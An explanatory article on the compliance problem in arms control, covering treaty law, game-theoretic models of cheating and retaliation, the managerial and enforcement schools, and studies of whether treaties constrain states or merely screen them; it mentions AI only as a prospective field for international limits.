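# The compliance problem in arms control: what rules for dangerous technologies achieve when some refuse to follow them

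## What is the compliance problem?

The compliance problem in arms control is the difficulty of getting states to follow limits on weapons when no higher authority can impose or enforce them. Inside a country, a legislature can impose a rule on people who oppose it, and police and courts can act against anyone who breaks it. States have nothing comparable. They limit weapons mainly through treaties, and a government that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it, cheat on it or leave it. International limits on fishing and pollution face the same problem, and scholars of those fields have developed much of the theory. Anyone who proposes international limits on AI now faces it too.

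### Consent, exit and the missing police force

*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010), a review of political science research, estimates that about 3,000 treaties are in effect among groups of states and another 27,000 between pairs. A state takes on a treaty's obligations by ratifying it, or formally confirming its consent, in most countries after a vote in the legislature. No state has to ratify a treaty. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the ground rules. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. The narrow exception is a treaty rule that becomes customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states habitually do. Such a rule also binds states outside the treaty, though a state that objects regularly while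 the custom is forming can be exempt.

Most treaties also have an exit clause. In a random sample of 142 agreements reported in Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*, 60 per cent had one, though more than half of the security agreements did not. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that members may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Some of the best-known arms control treaties, however, have a generous clause. The 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has similar wording. In both, the state that wants to leave judges whether the condition holds. Withdrawals are still uncommon. Helfer counted 1,546 between 1945 and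 2004 from a pool of 5,416 multilateral agreements, and only 191 of those agreements had lost any members.

Taking a state to court for breaking an agreement also requires that state's consent. By its own account, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court in The Hague, can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot open a case on its own initiative. Its judgments bind the parties. If the loser ignores one, the winner may turn to the UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states that can order measures against the loser. The Council has never used that power to enforce a judgment, according to Wiheba (2024), in *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court*. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can veto such a step.

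In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States then vetoed a draft resolution that called for full and immediate compliance, as Security Council Report's *S/18428* records. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* treats the veto as a means of avoiding the reparations that the Court had ordered. The UN General Assembly then passed a non-binding appeal, *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), by 94 votes to 3 with 47 abstentions. This is a problem for arms control because the five states with a veto also have the five largest nuclear arsenals.

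### Compliance, effectiveness and participation

Most states keep most of their treaty obligations, but this does not show that the treaties changed their behaviour. Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the rule causes, compared with what would have happened without it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, showed that states can comply with treaties that have no effect on them. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, factories cut output and pollution fell. The governments were suddenly in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out. Raustiala expected the breaches to return once the economies recovered.

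A rule can also change behaviour when most people break it. Most drivers on American freeways exceed the speed limit, but the limit still slows some of them down. Montana provided a rough test when it replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. In the first few months, the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent. Most of these drivers came from out of state, though, and the lack of a numerical limit may have drawn them there.

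In arms control, it is seldom possible to compare what states do with and without a treaty. Nobody can observe a world without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Raustiala points out that it requires many states to go without nuclear weapons, which they were doing anyway. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works. The rate is also hard to measure. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) notes that negotiators often write obligations loosely enough to permit several readings, and that governments often keep their conduct ambiguous on purpose.

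Participation, meaning which of the relevant actors have accepted the rule, is a separate matter. A state can breach only a treaty it belongs to. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (1999) argued that if nothing deters a state from leaving a treaty, its compliance is moot, because it can give notice and withdraw. He also argued that a credible penalty big enough to keep a member from leaving will keep it from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) insisted that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Full membership proves little by itself, since negotiators can get every state to sign by demanding almost nothing.

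### Who refuses, and how

A refuser is an actor that stays out of a regime (a set of rules with the bodies and practices that support them), leaves it, or breaks its rules on purpose. Each of these acts calls for a different response.

Russia never joined the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, so its mines do not violate the treaty. Members can only use offers or threats to change what an outsider gains or loses by staying out.

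The Soviet Union, by contrast, broke whaling rules while remaining a treaty member in apparently good standing. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set catch quotas at roughly the level the industry wanted. Even so, Raustiala notes, evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data to appear to comply, and may have exceeded its quotas by a wide margin. Secret cheating is difficult to detect in time, and until it is detected, the other members keep restraining themselves in the belief that everyone is doing the same.

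When a state leaves a treaty openly, there is nothing to detect. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have now left the landmine ban. Poland was the last of them to leave, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty requires a departing state to explain its reasons in full, but the state can leave even if other members reject them. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, the political scientist Averell Schmidt found that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the remaining members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. A government that fears invasion may consider that damage minor. Ukraine, which is at war, has instead declared the treaty "suspended", which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow.

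The compliance problem also includes actors that are never asked to join a treaty, such as a militia that lays mines or a company that trains AI models. Armed groups and companies do not ratify arms control treaties, and the International Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over corporations. A treaty constrains them only through a government that writes the rule into its own law and enforces it. In a capable state, they are the easiest refusers to deal with because the police can enforce that law. Where the government is weak or quietly supports them, the treaty does not constrain them at all.

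### From norm to coercion

Governments can support a limit in many ways, ranging from purely voluntary to fully enforced. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply. Enforcement means penalizing an actor for breaking or rejecting a rule.

| Arrangement | What supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Shared expectations and the fear of disgrace | The non-use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945 |
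| Public pledge | The reputation of whoever made it | American and Soviet announcements in 1991 of cuts in short-range nuclear weapons |
| Treaty without inspection | A legal duty, and whatever other states can see for themselves | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 |
| Treaty with inspection | Evidence that inspectors gather on site | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
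| Treaty with penalties | Costs that the parties lay down in advance | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer, with trade restrictions against non-members |
| Coercion by outsiders | Sanctions or force, with or without the target's consent | Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 |

The order describes how much compulsion stands behind a limit, not how well the limit works. Simmons points out that treaties may contain both "must" and "should", and a treaty full of "should" may constrain a government less than a pledge that journalists and rivals are watching. Penalties usually hurt the states that impose them as well as the target, so even a severe threat can fail to be believable. The law also limits coercion. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. Such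 force may stop a weapons programme for a time, but it cannot produce a valid treaty. The article is usually read as not covering trade pressure.

### Why both sides arm

Suppose two rival states must each decide once whether to build a weapon, without knowing the other's choice. In the table below, the first number in each cell is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets. Higher numbers are better.

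| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by arming. A therefore does better to arm whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 that mutual restraint offered. Game theorists call this structure the prisoners' dilemma. It doesn't require either state to be foolish or malicious. Greed is one motive for arming, but a state with no wish to exploit its rival would still arm to avoid being left with 0.

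A promise made beforehand does not help, because it doesn't change the payoffs in the table. An outside enforcer would help. Suppose a third party imposes a fine of 3 on any state that arms. Arming against a restrained rival now yields 2 instead of 5, which is worse than the 3 from restraint, and arming against an armed rival yields −2, which is worse than the 0 from restraint. Both states therefore choose restraint, and neither has to pay the fine. Any fine above 2 has this result. Barrett makes the general point that an enforceable agreement can produce mutual restraint even when the game is played only once, but that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries.

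Much depends on whether the numbers are right. If a lone armer gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the weapon is costly and of little use against a peaceful neighbour, each side prefers to restrain if the other does (3 against 2) and to arm if the other does (1 against 0). The only reason left to arm is fear that the other side will, so good information about the rival may be enough to keep both at 3. Barrett warns against assuming that this milder game is the usual one, and his warning applies with some force to weapons that promise a decisive advantage. Rival governments may also disagree about which game they are in, and the one that sees a decisive advantage will arm. Real states also deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate, which changes the calculation considerably.

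The single round still shows most plainly why people worry about voluntary limits. If B is certain to arm, A's restraint lowers A's own result from 1 to 0 and raises B's from 1 to 5. Five of Russia's neighbours have in effect decided that the landmine ban had put them in A's position. But the table assumes that the weapon is worth having and that nothing A does can change B's mind, and it leaves out every other country. Where those assumptions are wrong, a state that holds back may lose little, or may lead others to hold back too. Any regime that some actors reject therefore raises the question of when restraint by the others helps and when it only rewards those who refuse.

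## Do treaties work without enforcement?

Governments seldom punish one another for breaking treaties, yet they keep most of the treaties they join. Scholars disagree about why. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the US Air Force, argued that punishment has little to do with compliance. They held that most breaches are not deliberate and that the parties do better to solve the problem together than to retaliate. Their critics named this the managerial school. The rival enforcement school, which relies on game theory, holds that states comply largely because their treaties require so little of them, and that a demanding treaty needs a serious threat of punishment.

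### The managerial view

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) treated a general tendency of states to comply with treaties as a working assumption and gave reasons for finding it plausible. They thought nobody could measure how often states comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score such a record. One reason to expect compliance is that officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule rather than repeatedly reconsider whether it is worthwhile. Anyone who proposes an outright breach also has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy. States help to write the treaties they join, so the text reflects their interests at least in part. During the cold war, the Pentagon repeatedly testified that arms treaties with the Soviet Union made its own planning easier. Finally, governments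 feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes thought the best evidence for this was the care governments take in drafting treaties, which would make little sense if governments felt free to ignore them.

In their 1993 paper "On Compliance", Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes accepted that states sometimes break treaties on purpose, but thought it uncommon. They cited the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment.

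On this account, many apparent breaches come from vague wording. The 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences (the ABM Treaty) required each side to put its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and whether that counted as the edge was open to dispute. The Reagan administration, which wanted a missile defence in space, set up a legal unit to check that each planned test complied with the treaty. But it kept the unit's rules secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubted that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests vetted in the same way.

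Other breaches occur because states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported how much of the main ozone-destroying chemicals they used. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Rich states fall short too. Suppliers in the United States and West Germany sold to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, although both countries had undertaken to control such exports.

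The time needed to comply and changing circumstances explain much of the remaining noncompliance. A treaty that requires a country to rebuild an industry or dismantle an arsenal takes years to carry out, and conditions change in the meantime. A state may therefore appear to be violating the treaty at a given moment even though it is moving toward compliance.

The remedies follow from the causes. Procedures for settling disputes deal with vague wording, and money and technical advice deal with weak capacity. Transparency lets members see what the others are doing, which makes cheating harder to hide and reassures those who comply. When a state's conduct looks suspicious, the others ask it to explain itself and test each excuse in turn, until it must either comply or defy the rule openly. Chayes and Chayes called this "jawboning" and thought even powerful states found it very uncomfortable.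 Their main example from arms control is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Moscow eventually admitted was a breach of the ABM Treaty and agreed to remove.

The Chayeses also rejected perfect compliance as a standard. They argued that a treaty, like a speed limit, can survive a good deal of cheating if its central bargain holds. Most members will carry on even when some defect, because they still gain more than they lose. But the Chayeses acknowledged that beyond some number of defections, or after one flagrant breach by a major power, the arrangement might collapse. They offered no way to tell in advance where that point lies.

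### Easy treaties and deep ones

The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They agreed that states mostly comply and that enforcement is rare, but denied that this shows enforcement is unnecessary.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) compares treaty compliance to the performance of school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in each district and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra that rehearses less will choose easier music, Haydn rather than Mahler, to avoid embarrassing itself. She can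 learn very little from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. A high rate of compliance might therefore mean that states would keep any treaty without enforcement, or merely that they sign treaties that need no enforcement.

Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's depth of cooperation, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that bans a weapon nobody plans to build has almost no depth. A treaty that makes two rivals scrap half their missiles is deep, unless they already planned to scrap them. Unlike effectiveness, depth concerns what a treaty demands. To estimate what states would have done without the treaty, Downs and colleagues suggested using the situation at the time of signing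 or extending the earlier trend, and admitted that either estimate would be crude.

The two schools make different predictions about treaties that sharply changed what states were doing but had no penalties behind them. If enforcement is irrelevant, there should be many such treaties. If it matters, they should be rare, or members should often break them.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

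Game theorists expect deep treaties to need more enforcement, based on a model in which states play the arms dilemma repeatedly instead of once. According to Dai, a political scientist, this one model has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

In the single-round game, each state gets 3 if both restrain, 1 if both arm, and 5 if it arms while its rival restrains. Now suppose the game repeats with no fixed end, and each state follows what game theorists call the grim strategy, restraining until the other side arms and then arming forever. Suppose also that states value the future less than the present. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

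A state that always restrains gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating, and the bottom is the difference between the payoffs from successful cheating and mutual arming. If δ is high enough, the treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it because of how the other would respond to a breach.

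Compliance is harder to sustain when cheating yields more. If it yields 9 instead of 5, δ must be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. Slow detection also makes compliance harder to sustain. If a state can cheat for two rounds before its rival finds out, it gets 5 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71.

| Payoff from cheating, per round | Rounds before the rival responds | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
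|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.93 |

The discount factor, δ, is lower when states are impatient and when the contest may end soon. If there is a one-in-three chance each year that one side will collapse or that a new technology will make the weapon obsolete, δ cannot exceed 0.67. That is high enough to deter cheating if the rival detects it within a year, but not if detection takes two years.

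The condition shows only that restraint can last. Two states that expect each other to arm will still arm in every round, however patient they are. The condition also leaves out the payoff of 0 that a state gets when it restrains and its rival arms. That payoff doesn't change the temptation to cheat, but it may well determine whether a nervous government is willing to restrain first.

### From tariffs to arms

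Deterring a mild temptation to cheat doesn't require a threat as extreme as permanent retaliation. With δ at 0.95, two rounds of retaliation are enough to cancel the gain from a cheating payoff of 5, while a payoff of 9 requires four.

Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of trade. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain if both cut, but each gains most by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. A treaty can set any tariff level, and a country can cheat by a little or a lot. With a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the victim answers any breach with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even a threat never to cooperate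 again can support a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. That figure depends on the payoffs they assumed and can't be applied directly to real tariffs, let alone missiles, but the more general result is that retaliation can support cuts only up to a certain depth.

In arms control too, deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat. A state that secretly keeps its missiles while its rival scraps half gains far more than one that exceeds a loose ceiling by a few. Here too, states can retaliate without a central authority, and their response needn't take the same form as the breach. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) counts any threat that cancels the gain from cheating as enforcement, including threats to withhold a loan or break off other talks. How large the threat should be depends on what the cheat stands to gain, which may be much more than the victim loses.

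The assumption that the victim can always hit back carries over less well. A country hurt by a rival's tariff can raise its own the next year, but one facing a decisive weapon may be unable to respond, or may no longer exist. In the model, this means the cheat's payoff no longer drops to 1 after its rival reacts. If the cheat can expect 3 or more in every later round, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. The model is therefore more reassuring about weapons that give a modest and temporary advantage than about the weapons people fear most.

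States also often have worse information about breaches in arms control than in trade. Importers notice a higher tariff as soon as they pay it, while a state can hide a weapons programme for years. Downs noted that states can also mistake compliance for a breach, in trade as well as arms control. If a state answers every apparent breach in kind, a false alarm can start a spiral of retaliation between two parties that were both complying. He suggested that states demand stronger evidence before retaliating, then impose a heavier penalty. Politicians find this difficult because a leader who waits for proof can be accused of ignoring violations.

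Trade and security agreements also differ in how much they depend on who joins. A few countries can cut tariffs among themselves and enjoy most of the benefits while others stay out, but Downs noted that a security agreement that leaves out the difficult states may achieve almost nothing. He considered the landmine ban an exception because many of the countries that suffered from mines were willing to sign. By contrast, a ban on missile-defence research among developing countries would bring few benefits because it would leave out the states that matter.

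### What the arms treaties demanded

Downs and colleagues (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007) tested their argument on the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945. Some of these agreements limited no weapons. The agreement to set up a hot line between Washington and Moscow, for instance, gave neither side much reason to cheat.

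Other treaties, namely the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, banned certain weapons from places where neither superpower had a military purpose for a major weapons system or an affordable plan for one. The Chayeses had reported that no party deviated from these treaties over four decades. Downs and colleagues saw this as perfect compliance with undemanding rules. They added that each side probably expected the other to retaliate in kind against a dramatic breach, so some enforcement may have existed even though it was not written into the treaties.

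In 1972 neither side had the technology or the budget for a major missile defence, so the ABM Treaty was less demanding than it looks. The Soviet Union had a sparse system around Moscow, and the United States had announced a thin one against a possible Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Downs and colleagues expected the treaty to come under strain as the technology improved, because it would then forbid something a government wanted. They expected the stronger party to violate it. The United States instead withdrew lawfully in 2002, which fits their reasoning better than their exact prediction.

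The first limits on long-range nuclear missiles were also shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Both sides could add submarine missiles and improve what they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant cuts in launchers or bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads rise 40 per cent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons 50 to 70 per cent.

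Shallow treaties can still be useful. Downs and colleagues accepted that formal reassurance about a rival's intentions has value. Agreeing a ban before anyone wants a weapon can also help, because a ban may be hard to obtain later. But the record weakens the claim that decades of compliance with shallow treaties show what states would do under demanding ones.

Three agreements made deep cuts without any provisions for enforcement, so they fit badly with the argument that such cuts need it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a whole class of missiles. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe cut armies and equipment sharply. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent.

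Downs and colleagues conceded that there was "no easy answer". They were inclined to count the three as deep agreements that needed little enforcement, but insisted that many others would need more. They also questioned whether the treaties were as deep as they looked, because the comparison was with the arms policy of a Soviet system that no longer existed, and said nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the war. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the agreements of the early 1990s, but weaker for the INF treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved. And if every deep treaty counts as the result of a political change that made it easy, no case could show that states can cooperate deeply without enforcement.

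The enforcement school has stronger evidence on why states cheat. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was among the most ambitious arms agreements ever made, and its members often broke it. It didn't define "naval base" or "fortification", so some disputes over Japan's Pacific islands may have been honest. But a Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and neither vague wording nor lack of capacity is likely to explain this. Downs and colleagues offered such cases as counterexamples, not as typical breaches, but the cases do show that the causes named by the managerial school don't explain every breach.

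### The case against punishment

Managerial scholars reply that threats of punishment often don't work as the model assumes. Chayes and Chayes described sanctions as costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect. In the grim strategy, the punisher suffers as much as the cheat, since both sides' payoffs drop from 3 to 1 in every later round. After a breach, both would gain by forgiving it and cooperating again, so a cheat that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment.

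Punishment is also selective, because only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and sanctions work best against weak and economically vulnerable states. They can therefore look more like an exercise of power than law enforcement. Rearming to punish one violator of a treaty with many members also threatens every neighbour that complied.

At worst, punishing a violation destroys the agreement. Chayes and Chayes warned elsewhere that retaliation can set off a long series of counter-retaliations, often doing far more damage than the original breach, especially if that breach was minor or technical. The state that retaliates may also need the violator's support later. This argument against punishment is strongest when the breach is ambiguous and the treaty's main bargain is intact. It is weaker once a state has broken that bargain, because less of the agreement is left to protect.

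Downs replied that the rarity of punishment does not show that enforcement is unnecessary, since an effective threat does not have to be carried out. He also doubted that vague wording and weak capacity are always innocent causes of noncompliance. Negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree on it, in which case more talks may not settle it. Governments partly choose how much effort to put into implementation. If the usual response to a breach is financial help, other states may conclude that breaches are not serious.

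Downs and two colleagues read fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. They measured each agreement's depth by how far behaviour had changed since signing, and found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that states want penalties in treaties that ask a lot of them. It doesn't show that the penalties caused the change, because behaviour can change for other reasons. American chemical companies, for example, had found substitutes for ozone-destroying gases, which gave them an incentive to support the ban on those gases.

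Some of the disagreement is over what "enforcement" means. When managerial scholars call enforcement unimportant, they mostly mean formal sanctions, while game theorists count any consequence that a cheat would dislike. Chayes and Chayes, who are managerial scholars, wrote that a Soviet missile defence built in breach of the ABM Treaty would have provoked a hostile American reaction "across the board". A game theorist would call that a punishment strategy. The two sides still disagree about whether such informal reactions are enough to secure compliance with treaties that demand more than the ones states usually sign.

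Both schools cite the international rules against oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but nobody was watching, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes stressed that inspectors could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues stressed that a port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner some $20,000 a day. The new rule needed both easy inspection and penalties. It applied to private ships that had to enter foreign harbours to earn money, whereas a state that hides missiles on its own territory never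 has to bring them into a rival's port.

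## Do treaties change behaviour, or do only the willing sign?

Downs and colleagues suspected that states mostly sign treaties they would have kept anyway. If they are right, a useless treaty can look effective, because its members behave better than outsiders but would have done so without it. Social scientists call this a selection effect, in which observers mistake a difference that existed before anyone joined for an effect of membership. Studies of Alcoholics Anonymous have the same problem, since people choose whether to attend. The most detailed dispute over selection in treaty research concerns a rule about foreign currency. A similar dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been harder to settle.

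### A treaty that does nothing

Suppose 100 states sign a ban on a weapon that only ten of them ever wanted. Five of those ten build it anyway, so the compliance rate is 95 per cent overall but only 50 per cent among the states that wanted the weapon. The other five might not have built it even without a ban. The overall compliance rate would be 95 per cent whether the treaty stopped all five of them or none.

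Now add 20 states that refused to sign. Ten of them wanted the weapon, and five built it.

| | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 100 | 20 |
| Wanted the weapon | 10 | 10 |
| Built it | 5 | 5 |
| Builders as a share of all states in the group | 5% | 25% |
| Builders as a share of those that wanted it | 50% | 50% |

Signing made no difference among the states that wanted the weapon, but a researcher who compared 5 per cent with 25 per cent might still conclude that the treaty cuts the risk by four-fifths.

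To tell whether a treaty changes behaviour, researchers need to compare members and non-members that wanted the weapon equally. They can adjust for measurable differences, such as income or a hostile neighbour, but they can't measure what a government privately wants. The political scientist Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, comparing them afterwards with the healthy people who didn't reveals little about the drug. Medical researchers avoid this by assigning treatments at random, but nobody can assign treaties to states that way.

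### The currency dispute

A currency rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suits this question well, though it has little to do with weapons, because states choose whether to accept it and the IMF publishes data on their restrictions, which lets researchers count the breaches. Article VIII of the IMF's governing treaty forbids governments to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign debt. If a local firm owes money for imported machinery, the government must let it buy the foreign currency to pay. Countries can join the IMF without accepting this rule and keep their existing restrictions with no time limit, and about half had still not accepted it after 30 years. A government that accepts the rule can never formally withdraw its acceptance, but it can break the rule, and the IMF rarely punishes governments that do.

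Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used records for 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 to estimate the probability that a country would restrict payments in a given year. She held constant growth, reserves, balance of payments, exposure to swings in trade prices, use of IMF loans and the time since the country's last restrictions. The probability was 87 per cent for a country that had not accepted Article VIII and 69 per cent for one in the same position that had. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and shrank to about 2 points after five years.

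Simmons attributed compliance to reputation. A government that had recently lifted its restrictions needed to convince investors that it would not bring them back, and a legal promise made doing so more embarrassing. Pressure from the IMF was a less likely explanation, because countries borrowing from it were more likely to have restrictions. Among countries that had accepted the article, those with a strong rule of law complied more, as did those whose neighbours complied. Democracy made no difference. Some governments ignored the commitment altogether. The Dominican Republic, for example, had restrictions in all 31 years.

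Von Stein reanalysed the same data to see when behaviour changed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before signing. This is partly because the IMF usually pressed countries to remove their restrictions before accepting the article. But even long before signing, these countries restricted payments less than those that never signed. Von Stein inferred that signatories were a different kind of state from the start.

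Von Stein separated the effect of the commitment from the reasons for making it by estimating three equations together. They predicted whether a state would sign, whether a signatory would restrict payments, and whether a non-signatory would. The model allowed unmeasured influences on signing, such as a government's belief in open markets, to affect restrictions too. Among signatories, unmeasured influences that made states more likely to sign also tended to make them less likely to restrict payments (a correlation of −0.53). After accounting for this, she found that the commitment reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect in the standard model to selection. She suggested that Article VIII works mainly by screening out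 governments that do not intend to comply, because signing takes enough political effort to deter them.

In the same issue, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. They argued that a government that expects to comply may still face a crisis it did not foresee, and will then try harder than an uncommitted government to keep the rule because it has staked its reputation on it. They also argued that if countries removed restrictions in order to sign, the treaty deserves credit for that change. Von Stein had considered this possibility and doubted it, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing. The disagreement matters for the definition of effectiveness, since a rule causes the reforms that governments make in order to join. The timing alone can't show whether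 governments reformed in order to sign or signed because they had already reformed.

Simmons and Hopkins also objected that von Stein's model included a variable that was nonzero only for countries that had already signed. The variable therefore predicted signing almost perfectly, and this type of model cannot produce reliable estimates with such a variable in it. Simmons and Hopkins traced most of the gap between the two studies to how each accounted for the fact that countries become less likely to bring back restrictions the longer they have gone without them. When they reran the original analysis with von Stein's treatment of time and no correction for selection, the effect for countries one year past their last restriction was 12.4 points, compared with 12.9 in her selection model.

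They then tried matching, a method that pairs each signatory with a similar non-signatory. They began with 66 countries observed for four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. They looked for close matches on past restrictions and economic conditions among 1,634 six-year periods in which other countries, or the same countries at other times, did not sign. They also matched on openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and democracy, to capture political will. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 countries. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points.

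| Study | Method | Estimated reduction in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Holds measured economic conditions constant | 18 points in a typical comparison, about 27 at the peak |
| Von Stein | Also models unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches signatories with similar non-signatories | 24 points in the year after signing (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1) |

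The last estimate is imprecise, and matching cannot correct for anything the researchers failed to measure. The comparison also largely excludes the countries that reformed early, on which von Stein's argument rests. In one of the matched samples, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent in the four years before signing. Even the smaller estimates are not trivial. On one of the lowest, a country that had gone a year without restrictions had a 24 per cent chance of reimposing them if it had not signed and an 11 per cent chance if it had. The evidence favours a real effect in the first year or two, though its size depends heavily on the method.

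It is less clear how much of this applies to weapons, because they are easier to hide than currency restrictions and the officials who want them may value them far more than their country's reputation abroad.

### Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped anyone?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 and with more than 190 members, may deserve some of the credit. Danny Bressler (2021) reviewed the arguments in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Optimists say that inspections make cheating riskier and that operators of civilian reactors have an interest in keeping their governments compliant. Pessimists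 reply that states joined because they had already decided against the bomb. South Africa, for example, began dismantling its nuclear weapons before it joined in 1991.

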